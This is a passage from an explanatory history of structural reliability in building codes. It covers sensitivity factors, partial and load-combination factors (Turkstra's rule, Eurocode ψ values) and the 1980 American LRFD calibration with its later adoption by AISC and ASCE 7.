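Each sensitivity factor contains the standard deviations of both resistance and load, even though the formulas for the design values put the two on separate sides of the check. When the load scatter doubles and the designer strengthens the member to restore β, the factor on resistance falls from 1.33 to 1.25, although the material is no less variable than before. A committee writing a steel code would therefore need a different resistance factor for every kind of load. The calculation is also circular, because the designer needs the sensitivity factors to choose a member size, and they depend on that size.

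Lind found a way out by replacing the square root with a straight-line approximation:

√(σ_R² + σ_S²) ≈ 0.75(σ_R + σ_S)

Requiring the mean margin to be at least β times this sum gives

μ_R(1 − 0.75βV_R) ≥ μ_S(1 + 0.75βV_S)

The left side now contains only resistance and the right side only load, so separate committees can work on them. The approximation is 6% too high when the two standard deviations are equal and 5% too low when one is three times the other. The error grows at larger ratios, and when one standard deviation is ten times the other, both the approximation and the margin are 18% too low.

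The Eurocodes use the same device with slightly different numbers, 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load. Köhler traces these to work that König and colleagues published in 1981. The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1, and the excess is a deliberate allowance for cases in which the true sensitivity factors differ from the fixed ones. If a designer uses only as much material as the check requires, and both variables are normal, the member's actual index is

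β_actual = β_target × (0.8α_R + 0.7α_S)

where α_R and α_S are the true sensitivity factors. For a target of 3.8, the value that the Eurocodes recommend for ordinary buildings over 50 years, equal standard deviations give 4.03. The actual index stays at or above 3.8 as long as the standard deviation of the load effect is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the resistance. Köhler states slightly wider limits, at which this formula gives about 3.7, a small shortfall.

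The shortfall is no longer small when one variable dominates. The index falls towards 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 if nearly all the uncertainty is in the load, and towards 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 if nearly all of it is in the resistance. Köhler therefore gives a sensitivity factor of 1 for a dominating variable. Ordinary code factors do not include this correction, so a light roof under very variable snow can again end up less reliable than a heavy one.

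### From scatter to a partial factor

With the sensitivity factors fixed, a committee can calculate a material factor from the material's own scatter. Suppose the strength is lognormal with median m and a small coefficient of variation V. The standard deviation of its logarithm is then close to V. The 5% fractile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the characteristic strength is

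f_k = m × exp(−1.645V)

The design strength lies 0.8β standard deviations down:

f_d = m × exp(−0.8βV)

The partial factor is the ratio of the two:

γ_m = f_k ÷ f_d = exp((0.8β − 1.645)V)

At β = 3.8 the multiplier of V is 3.04 − 1.645, or about 1.4. The factor is 1.07 for a material with V = 0.05, 1.15 for V = 0.10 and 1.23 for V = 0.15. Codes often use larger factors, partly because the factors must also cover errors in dimensions and in the resistance calculation. The characteristic value already accounts for more than half of the distance from median to design strength (1.645 out of 3.04 standard deviations).

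Hungary's 1950 divisor, 1 + 3s, used almost the same multiple of the scatter, because dividing by 1 + 3s is nearly the same as multiplying by exp(−3s) when the scatter s is small. The 3 was chosen by judgement, whereas 3.04 is calculated from a fixed share and a target, and judgement is now used to choose the target.

Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, use this formula to calculate the value of inspection. Rejecting substandard batches reduces the scatter of the material that reaches the site, and a smaller V justifies a smaller factor. For a masonry wall, they find that combined controls could lower the factor from 1.5 to about 1.38 and save about 8% of the material. Most of the benefit comes from controlling the masonry units and the workmanship, and very little from testing the mortar. But they keep the material's sensitivity factor at 0.8. As a material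 becomes more uniform, the load accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty, and eventually its fixed sensitivity factor of 0.7 is too low. The saving is therefore harder to justify where the load already accounts for most of the uncertainty.

Design loads are calculated in the same way. With a sensitivity factor of 0.7 and a β of 3.8, the design load has a probability of Φ(−2.66), or about 0.4%, of being exceeded in the reference period. Its size depends on the distribution. For the 50-year snow load, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.26, the design load is 1.69 times the mean with a normal distribution and 2.01 times the mean with a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly or lifetime maxima.

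A secondary load needs much less margin, because a small variance adds little to the total. Köhler gives the Eurocode sensitivity factor for such a load as 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With the same Gumbel distribution, the load's design value drops from 2.01 to 1.26 times the mean.

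## Combining loads that rarely peak together, from 1970

Most variable loads stay far below their maximum for nearly all of a building's life, so when one peaks, the others are usually at an ordinary level. This is another reason to give a secondary load less margin.

Suppose a column has a specified live load of 100 kN and a specified wind load of 100 kN. In the National Bureau of Standards statistics, the greatest live load in 50 years averages 100 kN and the greatest wind load 78 kN. At a randomly chosen moment, the wind load averages only about 1 kN, and the live load averages 24 kN if loads on 37 m² of floor affect the column. The column carries about 101 kN on average when the live load peaks, and about 102 kN when the wind load peaks. Adding the two 50-year maxima gives 178 kN, which few such columns would ever carry.

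### How often two rare loads coincide

Suppose one load occurs λ1 times a year on average and lasts d1 years each time, while an independent load occurs λ2 times a year and lasts d2. They overlap if either begins while the other is acting. Load 2 begins during load 1 at a rate of λ1 × d1 × λ2, and load 1 begins during load 2 at a rate of λ2 × d2 × λ1. The total is

coincidence rate = λ1λ2(d1 + d2)

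Two one-day loads that each occur once in 50 years on average coincide about 2.2 times in a million years (0.02 × 0.02 × 2/365 per year). The chance that they coincide at all during a structure's 50-year life is about 1 in 9,000.

Two one-day loads that each occur once a year coincide about once in 180 years. If one of them is instead snow that lies for two months, the rate rises about 30 times. Frequency matters even more than duration, because it enters the formula twice. A designer can therefore nearly ignore the coincidence of two extreme short loads, but not always that of two fairly high ones.

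### Turkstra's rule

In 1970 the engineer Carl Turkstra proposed a rule that avoids calculating coincidence rates. It takes each variable load in turn at its lifetime maximum and adds the others at their value at an arbitrary moment. The largest of these totals stands for the greatest combined load:

max Z ≈ max over i of [max X_i + Σ X_j], with j ≠ i

X_i is the maximum value of one load over the structure's life, and each X_j is the value of another load at an arbitrary moment. A structure with n variable loads needs n checks. For dead load D, live load L and wind W, the checks are D + L_max + W and D + L + W_max. Dead load is always present, so it appears in full in both.

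Early American steel proposals followed this idea but adjusted the companion values. In *Load factors for wind and snow loads*, Ravindra and Galambos (1975) combined the lifetime maximum snow load with the yearly maximum wind load, rather than the wind load at an arbitrary moment. This is sensible because snow can lie long enough to meet several storms. The choice makes a large difference, since they put the average yearly maximum wind pressure at 0.49 times the 50-year pressure, and the average daily maximum, from one year of records at 13 places, at only 0.07 times.

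### Dividing a structure's life into intervals

J. Ferry Borges and M. Castanheta, two engineers in Lisbon, published a more detailed model in 1971. It divides a structure's life into intervals and treats each load as constant within its own intervals and independent from one interval to the next. A floor load might change every ten years, when a new tenant moves in, and a wind load every day. In the generalised form that the National Bureau of Standards describes, the probability that the maximum of a load over r intervals stays below x is

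F_max(x) = [1 − p(1 − F(x))]^r

where p is the probability that the load is present in an interval and F is the distribution of its size when present. The calculation starts with the load that changes most often. It finds that load's maximum within one interval of the next slower load, adds the two, and repeats until it has included every load.

In an invented example, a building has five successive tenants in 50 years, each staying ten years and each with a 10% chance of loading the floors heavily. Each year has a 2% chance of a severe storm, so the chance of at least one during a tenancy is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The chance that a given tenancy has both a heavy floor load and a severe storm is therefore 1.8%, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the five is 8.8%.

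Turkstra's rule gives a lower probability. There is a 64% chance that the worst wind in 50 years is a severe storm and a 10% chance that the floor load is heavy at that moment, so the chance of both is 6.4%. Combining the heaviest floor load with the wind at an arbitrary moment adds almost nothing. The rule errs on the unsafe side here because it considers only the worst storm, and a slightly weaker storm may strike during a heavy tenancy after the worst one has struck during a light one.

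The National Bureau of Standards recognised that the rule is unconservative where loads are reasonably likely to peak together, or where the greatest total comes from two loads that are both near their maximum. It chose the rule anyway for its simplicity, and because structures often fail when one load reaches an extreme value. In studies that counted how often a combined load rises past a given level, the rule had also proved a good approximation in many practical cases. The interval model, by contrast, needs data on how often loads change and how often they are absent. Load surveys seldom provide these data, yet the calculated safety depends strongly on them. In the example above, doubling the share of heavy tenants raises the answer from 8.8% to 17%.

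The choice was reasonable given the quality of the load data. At ordinary levels of reliability, underestimating the failure probability by a quarter, as in the example, changes β by only about 0.1. Estimates of wind pressure differed by much more. In 1975 Ravindra and Galambos put the average lifetime maximum at 1.17 times the 50-year value, while the Bureau's 1980 report, which Galambos co-wrote, put it at 0.78.

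### Wen's load-coincidence method

Y. K. Wen's method of 1977 adds up the ways in which a combined load can exceed a given level. Chou, Mensing and colleagues (1980), in *Seismic Safety Margins Research Program Load Combination Project*, a report for the American nuclear regulator, describe it as one of the newer alternatives to Turkstra's rule. For two loads, the probability that the combined effect stays below a level s for T years is approximately

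exp[−T(λ1P1 + λ2P2 + λ12P12)]

P1 is the probability that load 1 exceeds s when it acts alone, P2 is the same for load 2, and P12 is the probability that the two together exceed s when they coincide. λ12 is the rate at which they coincide.

Suppose each load occurs once a year for one day, exceeds s alone with a probability of 0.001, and exceeds it together with the other with a probability of 0.1. The loads acting alone then exceed s at a total rate of 0.002 a year. They coincide at a rate of 0.0055 a year, which adds 0.0055 × 0.1, or 0.00055, about a fifth of the total. If each load lasts a week, coincidences cause about two-thirds of the total. An engineer can therefore use the method to tell when coincidence can safely be neglected, which is not possible with Turkstra's rule. However, someone has to estimate a rate and a duration for every load, and a probability for every combination.

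### From the one-third stress increase to companion loads

Older American codes used a single allowance for loads acting at the same time. When wind acted with live load, the designer could raise the allowable stresses by a third or, equivalently, multiply the total load by 0.75. Chou and colleagues call the size of this allowance "largely based on judgment".

The reduction also applied to dead load, even though dead load is present in every storm. Suppose a member carries 100 kN of dead load, 10 kN of live load and 20 kN of wind. The reduced total with wind is 0.75 × 130, or 97.5 kN, which is less than the 110 kN of dead and live load alone, so the wind does not affect the design. No wind load smaller than a third of the combined dead and live load could affect the size of a member.

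The American format of 1980 replaced the allowance with companion loads. A companion load is a variable load taken at a reduced value because another variable load is at its maximum. Three of the combinations that the National Bureau of Standards recommended were

1.4D, 1.2D + 1.6L and 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L

For the same member, these give 140, 136 and 151 kN. Wind now governs and raises the required strength by about 8%, from 140 to 151 kN.

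Ravindra and Galambos thought that companion loads would have essentially the same effect as the 0.75 multiplier. This is roughly right if dead, live and wind loads are equal, since wind then raises the required strength by 12.5% with the multiplier and by 7% with companion loads. It is wrong for members that carry mostly dead load, the ones that the multiplier left with too little margin against wind.

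The idea later became standard. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) quotes the commentary to the 2002 edition of ASCE 7, the successor to the A58 load standard, which explains its combinations as a permanent dead load plus one variable load at its lifetime maximum. Codes for allowable stress design also adopted reduced companion loads. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) warns designers who use these combinations against also raising the allowable stress by a third, because doing so counts the low probability of loads peaking together twice and makes the design unsafe.

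### The Eurocode ψ factors

The Eurocodes reach a similar result by separating two adjustments that the American factor of 0.5 on live load combines, the safety margin and the reduction for loads rarely peaking together. They keep the partial factor unchanged and multiply the characteristic load by a separate factor, ψ. Each variable load therefore has four representative values, the characteristic value and three reduced ones, as Denton (2010) explains in training material for the Eurocodes.

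BSI's *EN 1990* (2002) defines the reduced values by their purpose:

- ψ0 gives the combination value, for a load that accompanies another variable load in a strength check. It also applies to serviceability limits that leave lasting damage, such as permanent cracks.
- ψ1 gives the frequent value, for checks involving accidents such as explosions and for reversible effects such as temporary deflection. In buildings, the load exceeds this value for about 1% of the reference period.
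- ψ2 gives the quasi-permanent value, for long-term effects such as the slow deformation of concrete. A floor load exceeds it about half the time. For wind it is usually zero.

The standard recommends these values for buildings, and each country can set its own.

| Load | ψ0 | ψ1 | ψ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors in homes and offices | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Floors in storage areas | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
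| Snow, at most sites up to 1,000 m outside the Nordic countries | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Storage floors get no reduction in a strength check, because a warehouse may well be full when a storm arrives.

A committee can derive ψ0 for the snow load used earlier, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.26. Its design value was 2.01 times the mean as the leading load and 1.26 times the mean as a secondary load, a ratio of 0.63. Both values refer to the greatest snow load in 50 years. In the model of Ferry Borges and Castanheta, if the leading load changes every ten years, it need only be combined with the greatest snow load in one ten-year interval. With a Gumbel distribution, shortening the period from 50 years to ten lowers the maximum by 0.78 × 0.26 × ln 5, or 0.33, times the mean. The secondary design value falls to 0.93 times the mean and the ratio to 0.47, close to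 the recommended 0.5.

When the full wind load is applied, the Eurocodes keep 70% of an office's design floor load, while the American combination keeps 31% (0.5 ÷ 1.6). Part of the difference probably arises because the Eurocode factor, ψ0, allows for the greatest floor load during an interval, whereas the American factor is based on the load at an arbitrary moment.

Researchers have also disagreed on how to calculate these factors. Turkstra and Madsen (1980), in *Load Combinations in Codified Structural Design*, derived combination factors for several alternative code formats. Caprani and Khan, in the 2023 preprint *Determination of load combination factors for code calibration*, argue that the subject has still received little attention compared with partial factors. In their example of a floor load and wind, design values based on fixed sensitivity factors imply ψ factors of 0.64 and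 0.52, while a full reliability calculation implies 0.93 and 0.90. The gap for wind is partly artificial, because the example lets the wind change only twice a year. The textbook that supplied the example specified 360 changes but used two in its calculation, and Caprani and Khan kept two so that readers could compare results.

With three or more variable loads, the full calculation gives a different ψ for the same load in each combination. Code writers usually take the largest, which is safe but wasteful, especially when engineers assess existing structures. Caprani and Khan instead calculate how far the sum of all the factored loads exceeds the member's capacity, and divide this excess among the companion loads. If three factored loads of 100 kN act on a member that can carry 200 kN, each ψ is 0.5, since 100 + 50 + 50 = 200. The formula can give a negative ψ for a load that is much smaller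 than the others.

### Loads with a common cause

In their basic form, all these methods treat the loads as independent, an assumption that Annex C of EN 1990 states where it derives ψ0. The assumption is reasonable for wind and office furniture, but not for wind and waves, which often come from the same storm. Suppose a severe wind occurs once in 50 years and half of these winds come with equally rare waves. The two then coincide once in 100 years, about 4,600 times as often as the formula for independent one-day loads predicts.

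Correlation also increases the scatter of the total load. Suppose the earlier member, with a mean resistance of 200 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN, carries two loads, each with a mean of 50 kN and a standard deviation of 14.1 kN, and all variables are normal. If the loads are independent, β is still 3.54. If they always rise and fall together, β drops to 2.89 and the failure probability rises from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 500.

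One remedy is to replace the independent rate with a conditional probability. Chou and colleagues did this for nuclear plants, where an earthquake can break a pipe and the broken pipe puts a further load on other components. They multiplied together the rate of windstorms, their average duration, the rate of earthquakes, and the probability of a pipe break given both events. Their method also allows for the delay before the pipe breaks.

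Even loads with a common cause may not peak together. Two vibrations in the same earthquake can peak seconds apart, so many designers combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Peaks of 30 and 40 kN then count as 50 kN instead of 70. Chou and colleagues accept some chance of exceeding the result, but point out that this chance is significant in a severe earthquake.

Engineers can also adapt Turkstra's rule to dependent loads by taking the companion load at its likely value when the leading load peaks. *Extensions of Turkstra's rule and their application*, a paper in *Structural Safety*, deals with such load effects. Offshore engineers often treat the storm as a single event. Without joint statistics, the Norwegian offshore standard NORSOK N-003 combines wind and waves, each with a 1% annual chance of being exceeded, with a current that has a 10% annual chance.

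The general Eurocode rules for buildings are simpler. Under BSI's 2002 text, designers should not combine loads that cannot physically occur together, but the recommended ψ0 for wind is 0.6 whatever load the wind accompanies. Rules for particular kinds of structure can be more specific. An amendment of March 2026, which appears in BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), added separate application rules for coastal structures, where one storm can bring strong wind, high waves and high water.

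## Calibrating load and resistance factor design in the United States, from 1978

The American load combinations came from a study that four engineers carried out in 1979 to head off a practical problem. Committees for different materials had begun to derive their own factors. In 1978 Pinkham and Hansell, in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings*, presented the steel industry's draft of load and resistance factor design (LRFD), the North American format in which factored loads must not exceed a factored resistance. For a steel member in tension, the check was

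0.9R ≥ 1.1(1.1D + 1.4L)

where D and L are average dead and live loads, and the outer 1.1 allows for errors in the structural analysis. Masonry or timber would have needed different load factors, because the best values depend on the scatter of the strength as well as that of the loads. Yet one building may have concrete floors, a steel frame and aluminium curtain walls. Its designer would have had to factor the same loads differently for each material.

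Ellingwood agreed in 1978 to lead the work on a common set of factors. In the summer of 1979, Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor, a concrete specialist from the University of Alberta, joined him at the National Bureau of Standards. Their report, NBS Special Publication 577, appeared in June 1980. They wrote it for the committee responsible for the A58 load standard, which already specified loads for all buildings and left strengths to the committees for individual materials.

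In his retrospective for NIST, Ellingwood doubts that the work would have succeeded under any other body, because engineers saw the Bureau's building centre as representing the whole profession. He was describing his own employer, but the point is plausible, since concrete and timber engineers had little reason to accept load factors from a project that steel producers had sponsored.

### The reliability of existing designs

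The four engineers began with statistics, and for strength they usually combined errors in the formula, the material and the dimensions, as in the steel beam described earlier. Concrete beams with high-strength bars averaged 1.05 times their nominal (calculated) strength, with a coefficient of variation of 0.11. Inspected brick walls averaged more than five times their nominal strength.

The calibration used an average dead load of 1.05 times the calculated value, because many professionals felt that designers tend to underestimate it. Much of the variation in dead load comes from roofing, partitions and other non-structural items, so the same figures could be used for every structural material. The average 50-year live load equalled the value proposed for the new standard, and its coefficient of variation was 0.25, compared with more than 1 for earthquake load.

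The next step was to design, on paper, members that only just met the codes of the day, and to calculate β for each. The designs covered different floor areas and different ratios of variable to dead load. The National Bureau of Standards gives these typical results.

| Member | Loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | Dead and live | 4.7 |
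| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | Dead and live | 3.6 |
| Reinforced concrete beam in bending | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Steel beam | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | Dead and live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Dead, live and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 |

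Under snow, concrete beams reached 3.1 and steel beams 2.9. Where wind supplied most of the load, β fell towards 2.

The indices vary widely for designs that the profession considered acceptable. Under a normal distribution, an index of 7.4 would mean that about one brick wall in 15 trillion fails, which no conceivable data could support. An index of 2.0 would mean that one beam in 44 fails in shear within 50 years. Engineers would probably have noticed that rate if many beams had only just met the shear rules. Galambos therefore called the calculated reliability "notional". It serves to compare designs, and he warned against confusing it with the rate of actual failures, which he attributed to errors and omissions.

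### Targets from the middle of the range

The four engineers chose a target β of 3.0 for dead load combined with live or snow load, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquake. Assuming a normal distribution, these targets correspond to failure probabilities over 50 years of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. Failure here means that a member reaches its limit state, which may be far short of collapse.

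The engineers set these targets partly by judgement. The reliability indices ranged from 1.5 for some metal tension members to more than 7 for some walls, so a simple average would have depended on how many of each they included. They relied mainly on members in bending and compression, most of which had indices between 2.5 and 3.0, and chose 3.0 as the target for live and snow load. The earthquake target is midway between the values for steel beams in Boston and Los Angeles.

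They argued that codes evolve and that committees should change them cautiously. New designs should therefore be essentially the same overall as existing ones, but with smaller differences between one design and another.

### Fitting the load factors

For any one ratio of live to dead load, the reliability calculation gives the exact nominal resistance that a member needs to reach the target. A code with fixed factors gives a slightly different resistance. The four engineers looked for the factors that minimised

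Σ pᵢ (R_exact,i − R_code,i)²

where pᵢ is the weight of load ratio i. For steel beams, they gave the most weight (35%) to a live load twice the dead load. For concrete, which is heavier, they gave 45% to a live load half the dead load. These weights were their best estimates, without extensive data behind them, but the range of load ratios affected the result considerably more than the weights within it. Squaring the difference also treats a beam that is too weak as no worse than one that is equally too strong. The engineers knew of functions that penalise weak designs more heavily, but preferred a simple one for a first attempt.

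The researchers calibrating the factors fixed the dead load factor in advance. The best value by calculation was about 1.10, but they doubted that the profession would accept one so low and used 1.2. With that value fixed, the best values for the remaining factors differed greatly between materials.

| Member under dead and live load | Best live load factor | Best resistance factor | Resistance factor if the live load factor is 1.6 |
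|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | 2.10 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Concrete beam, high-strength bars | 1.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Concrete beam, ordinary bars | 1.61 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Timber beam (target 2.5) | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Brick wall (target 7.5) | 4.10 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how one load factor could serve all materials, so that designers would need only a single load calculation. If the common factor is too low for a material, a lower resistance factor, φ, makes up most of the difference. For a steel beam whose live load is twice its dead load, the best pair of factors and the common pair both require a nominal strength of 1.88 times the total load. The two pairs differ modestly at other ratios, with the common pair requiring about 9% more strength when the live load is half the dead load and 3% less when it is five times the dead load.

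A load factor of either 1.6 or 1.7 would have worked for live and snow load. The engineers chose 1.6 because it left the material committees slightly more room to adjust the resistance factor, φ.

The wind and earthquake factors needed one more adjustment. For a steel beam under wind, the best factors were 1.71 on the wind load and 1.11 on the resistance (φ). But the uncertainty in a beam's bending strength does not depend on the type of load, so φ should not change with it. Safety depends mostly on the ratio of the two factors, and 1.71 ÷ 1.11 is almost the same as 1.3 ÷ 0.85, so the engineers could use 1.3 on wind and keep φ in the same range as for other loads. For the same reason, they reduced the earthquake factor from 2.31 to 1.5. They also considered 1.3 for earthquake, to match wind, but earthquake loads vary too much for that factor to reach even the lower target.

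The recommended combinations, with the companion loads that follow from Turkstra's rule, were:

| Leading load | Combination | Target β |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load alone | 1.4D | none stated |
| Live load | 1.2D + 1.6L | 3.0 |
| Snow | 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W) | 3.0 |
| Wind | 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L | 2.5 |
| Earthquake | 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S) | 1.75 |
| Wind or earthquake against dead load | 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E) | 2.0 |

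The first line matters only when live load is less than about an eighth of dead load. Any fixed set of factors like this is a simplification. Köhler, Sørensen and Ellingwood explain in *Codes and standards for structural design* (2025) that most design standards still accept such formats because they let engineers make everyday decisions with simple calculations.

### Resistance factors for each material

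The report left the final step, choosing φ, to the material committees. It gave them charts that showed β for any φ, given the average and scatter of a member's strength. For a steel beam with equal dead and live load, a φ of 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, 0.85 gives 2.8 and 0.90 gives 2.5.

A committee could also set different target values of β within one material. In an example for concrete, the report used 3.0 for beams that bend visibly before they fail and 3.5 for sudden failures such as shear. For a beam with minimum shear reinforcement, the 3.5 target lowered φ to between 0.60 and 0.64. Steel engineers traditionally made connections safer than the members they join, and Galambos's draft factors of 1981 kept this difference, with a β of about 4 for connectors and 3 for members.

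With a resistance factor φ of 0.85, typical steel beams had reliability indices between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under the older rules. Beam sizes changed little, with a typical roof beam needing 4% more strength than before and a typical large-area floor beam 4% less. Across all the steel beams compared, the required strength ranged from 7% less to 18% more than before, with the largest increases under wind load.

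The steel committee eventually used its freedom to go below the target. Galambos (2006), in *Reliability of the Member Stability Criteria in the 2005 AISC Specification*, gives the reliability index β for the first LRFD specification for steel as 2.6. He also recalculated β with newer data, including 20,295 mill tests of yield stress. The steel had become much more uniform, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06 instead of 0.10, but β hardly changed. For a beam whose live load is three times its dead load, the logarithmic formula gives an increase from about 2.5 to 2.6, because most of the uncertainty is in the load.

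### Lower targets for wind and earthquake

The targets for snow and wind differ, although occupants presumably care little which load causes a roof to collapse. For wind, the gap came largely from the old one-third increase in allowable stresses. All the codes used in the calibration contained this increase in some form, and the new targets preserved its effect.

The four engineers knew this, and had reasons to think the real gap was smaller. Cladding and partitions carry some of the wind load, although designers usually ignore them. Wind also acts on the whole building, so many members share the load, and they are unlikely to all be weak. A heavy floor load, by contrast, may fall on a single beam. The calculations left out these effects. Structures also did not seem to be having problems.

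They therefore kept the lower values and offered the profession four options. Engineers could show by analysis or tests that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, show that the safety margin for dead, live and snow load was larger than necessary, justify a lower level of safety for wind and earthquake, or raise the wind and earthquake loads. They saw arguments for and against each option and left the choice to "what should be a profession-wide debate".

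This was defensible for a committee report that needed wide agreement, but the evidence was weaker for earthquakes than for wind. Many buildings face strong winds every year, whereas a building may stand for decades without a severe earthquake. The Bureau's own staff had investigated the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, in which part of the Olive View hospital collapsed. According to Ellingwood, this and similar investigations revealed deficiencies in the codes' safety provisions. Some of these may have concerned detailing rather than load factors, but they make the absence of apparent problems a poor argument.

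With equal targets, the target reliability index for wind acting against dead load would have risen from 2.0 to 2.5, and the wind load factor from 1.3 to 1.5.

### Adoption by the codes

The A58 standard included the load combinations in its 1982 edition. *Probability Based Load Criteria* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982) described the statistics and the reliability method in the first of two journal papers, which won the Norman Medal of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) the following year. The society later took over A58 as ASCE 7. AISC issued its first LRFD specification in 1986, and timber engineers followed with a standard in 1995.

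Concrete engineers had used separate load factors since 1956 and were slower to change them. According to Ellingwood, the new combinations appeared in an appendix to the 1996 concrete code. They moved into the main text only in 2002. For two decades, therefore, designers of mixed buildings could still face the problem that the common factors were supposed to remove.

Bridges needed their own calibration because the 1980 study excluded vehicle loads. Andrzej Nowak led that work for the bridge code of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which first appeared in LRFD form in 1994. He followed the same steps, compiling statistics, assessing existing designs, choosing a target and then setting factors. The target reliability index for bridge girders was 3.5, and the main strength combination multiplies most dead load by 1.25 and vehicle load by 1.75.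 Nowak used different load models and a period of 75 years, so the higher target does not by itself show that bridges are safer than buildings.

### The steel compromise of 2005

Many steel designers kept using allowable stresses after 1986, and AISC maintained separate specifications for allowable stress design and load and resistance factor design. Pinkham and Hansell had promised "new economies", but a typical floor beam became only a few per cent lighter. Designers were understandably reluctant to learn a new format for so small a saving.

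AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2005) combined the two methods in one document. Both now start from the same nominal strength, R. LRFD multiplies it by φ, and the allowable-strength method divides it by a safety factor, Ω. The remaining task was to derive Ω from φ. Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw (2006), in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification*, explain that AISC took the ratio at which it had calibrated the 1986 specification, a live load three times the dead load. The load factors of 1.2 and 1.6 then amount to a single factor of

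(1.2 + 1.6 × 3) ÷ 4 = 1.5

LRFD therefore requires 1.5(D + L) ≤ φR, and the older method requires D + L ≤ R ÷ Ω. The two give the same member if

Ω = 1.5 ÷ φ

For beams, φ is 0.90 and Ω is 1.67, which is the old factor of 5/3. Where steel can fracture, as at bolt holes, φ is 0.75 and Ω is 2.00.

The methods agree exactly only at the chosen ratio. For a beam, the nominal strength divided by the unfactored load must be at least:

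| Live load ÷ dead load | LRFD | Allowable strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.67 |

A designer who uses the older method provides about 12% more strength than LRFD requires when the ratio of live load to dead load is 0.5, and only 2% too little when it is 5. Because AISC matched the two methods at a ratio of 3, most of the error is on the safe side. Had it matched them at a ratio of 1, Ω for beams would have been 1.56, and a beam with a ratio of 5 would have been 9% too weak under LRFD. The compromise let engineers keep a familiar format but required some extra steel in heavy buildings.

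### From load factors to strength-level loads

The factors of 1.2 on dead load and 1.6 on live load remain in ASCE 7-22, the current edition. Those for other loads have changed considerably, though often with little effect on the design.

The wind load factor changed in two stages. In 1998 it rose from 1.3 to 1.6, but the standard introduced a separate multiplier, 0.85 for buildings, to account for the low chance that the strongest wind comes from the worst direction. The product is 1.36, so the net increase was about 5%. In 2010 the factor fell to 1.0, and new maps gave much higher wind speeds. For ordinary buildings in much of the country's interior, the mapped speed rose from 90 to 115 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, and (115 ÷ 90)² is 1.63, so the higher mapped speeds increased the calculated pressure by about as much as the old factor of 1.6 had.

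The new speeds are strength-level values, so designers compare their effects directly with the factored resistance. For ordinary buildings, the mapped speed has a 1 in 700 chance of being exceeded in any year, or about 7% over 50 years. On hurricane coasts, rare storms bring winds far above those of an ordinary bad year, so 1.6 times the 50-year pressure is more likely to be exceeded there than inland. A map can account for this difference place by place, so it treats hurricane coasts more consistently than a single national factor does.

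Earthquake loads had already moved to strength level, with a load factor of 1.0, by the 1995 edition. The 2022 edition made the same change for snow. A check with a load factor of 1.0 can therefore still have a margin.

### Whether calibration repeats old mistakes

A code calibrated to past practice can repeat the errors of that practice, as the lower reliability target for wind shows. Engineers could use reliability analysis to find the gap in reliability between wind and other loads, but not to determine which level was right.

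Past practice will also eventually expose a code that leaves ordinary members much too weak, because some will fail, but it may never expose one that makes them twice as strong as they need to be. The β of 7.4 for brick walls may be a case of such excess strength. The 1980 report suggested that masonry engineers could correct past practice by reducing the margin where the load acts near the centre of a wall and perhaps increasing it where the load acts far off centre.

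The usual reply is that existing structures are the only large record of the safety that society has accepted. No laboratory could test enough full-sized buildings to measure a failure probability of 1 in 740 or less, but the millions of beams and columns in service provide at least indirect evidence that the general level of safety is adequate.

A second advantage of calibration is that much of the error in doubtful statistics cancels, because the committee uses the same statistics to measure the old designs and to set the new ones. Suppose that existing members have an average strength of twice the average load effect, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13 for strength, and that nobody knows whether the coefficient for load is 0.2 or 0.3. The logarithmic formula gives a β of 2.91 in the first case and 2.12 in the second. If the committee used that β as its target for a new material whose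 strength has a coefficient of variation of 0.20, the required ratio of average strength to average load effect would be 2.28 in the first case and 2.15 in the second, a difference of 6%. With a fixed target of 3.0 chosen independently of existing designs, the required ratios would be 2.34 and 2.95, a difference of 26%.

The protection weakens as new designs move away from the old ones. It depends on the same error affecting both, so it does not help with a new kind of load or a material whose own statistics are wrong. The record of service also becomes weaker evidence, because the 1980 targets were slightly less conservative than existing practice for members that carry mostly dead load, and some of these members became lighter than the ones that had performed well. Beal's complaint about citing experience with larger margins to support smaller ones applies to these lighter members, although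 the reduction was at most 7% for the steel beams in the 1980 comparison.

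## The Eurocode partial factors and tests of their reliability, 1990 to 2026

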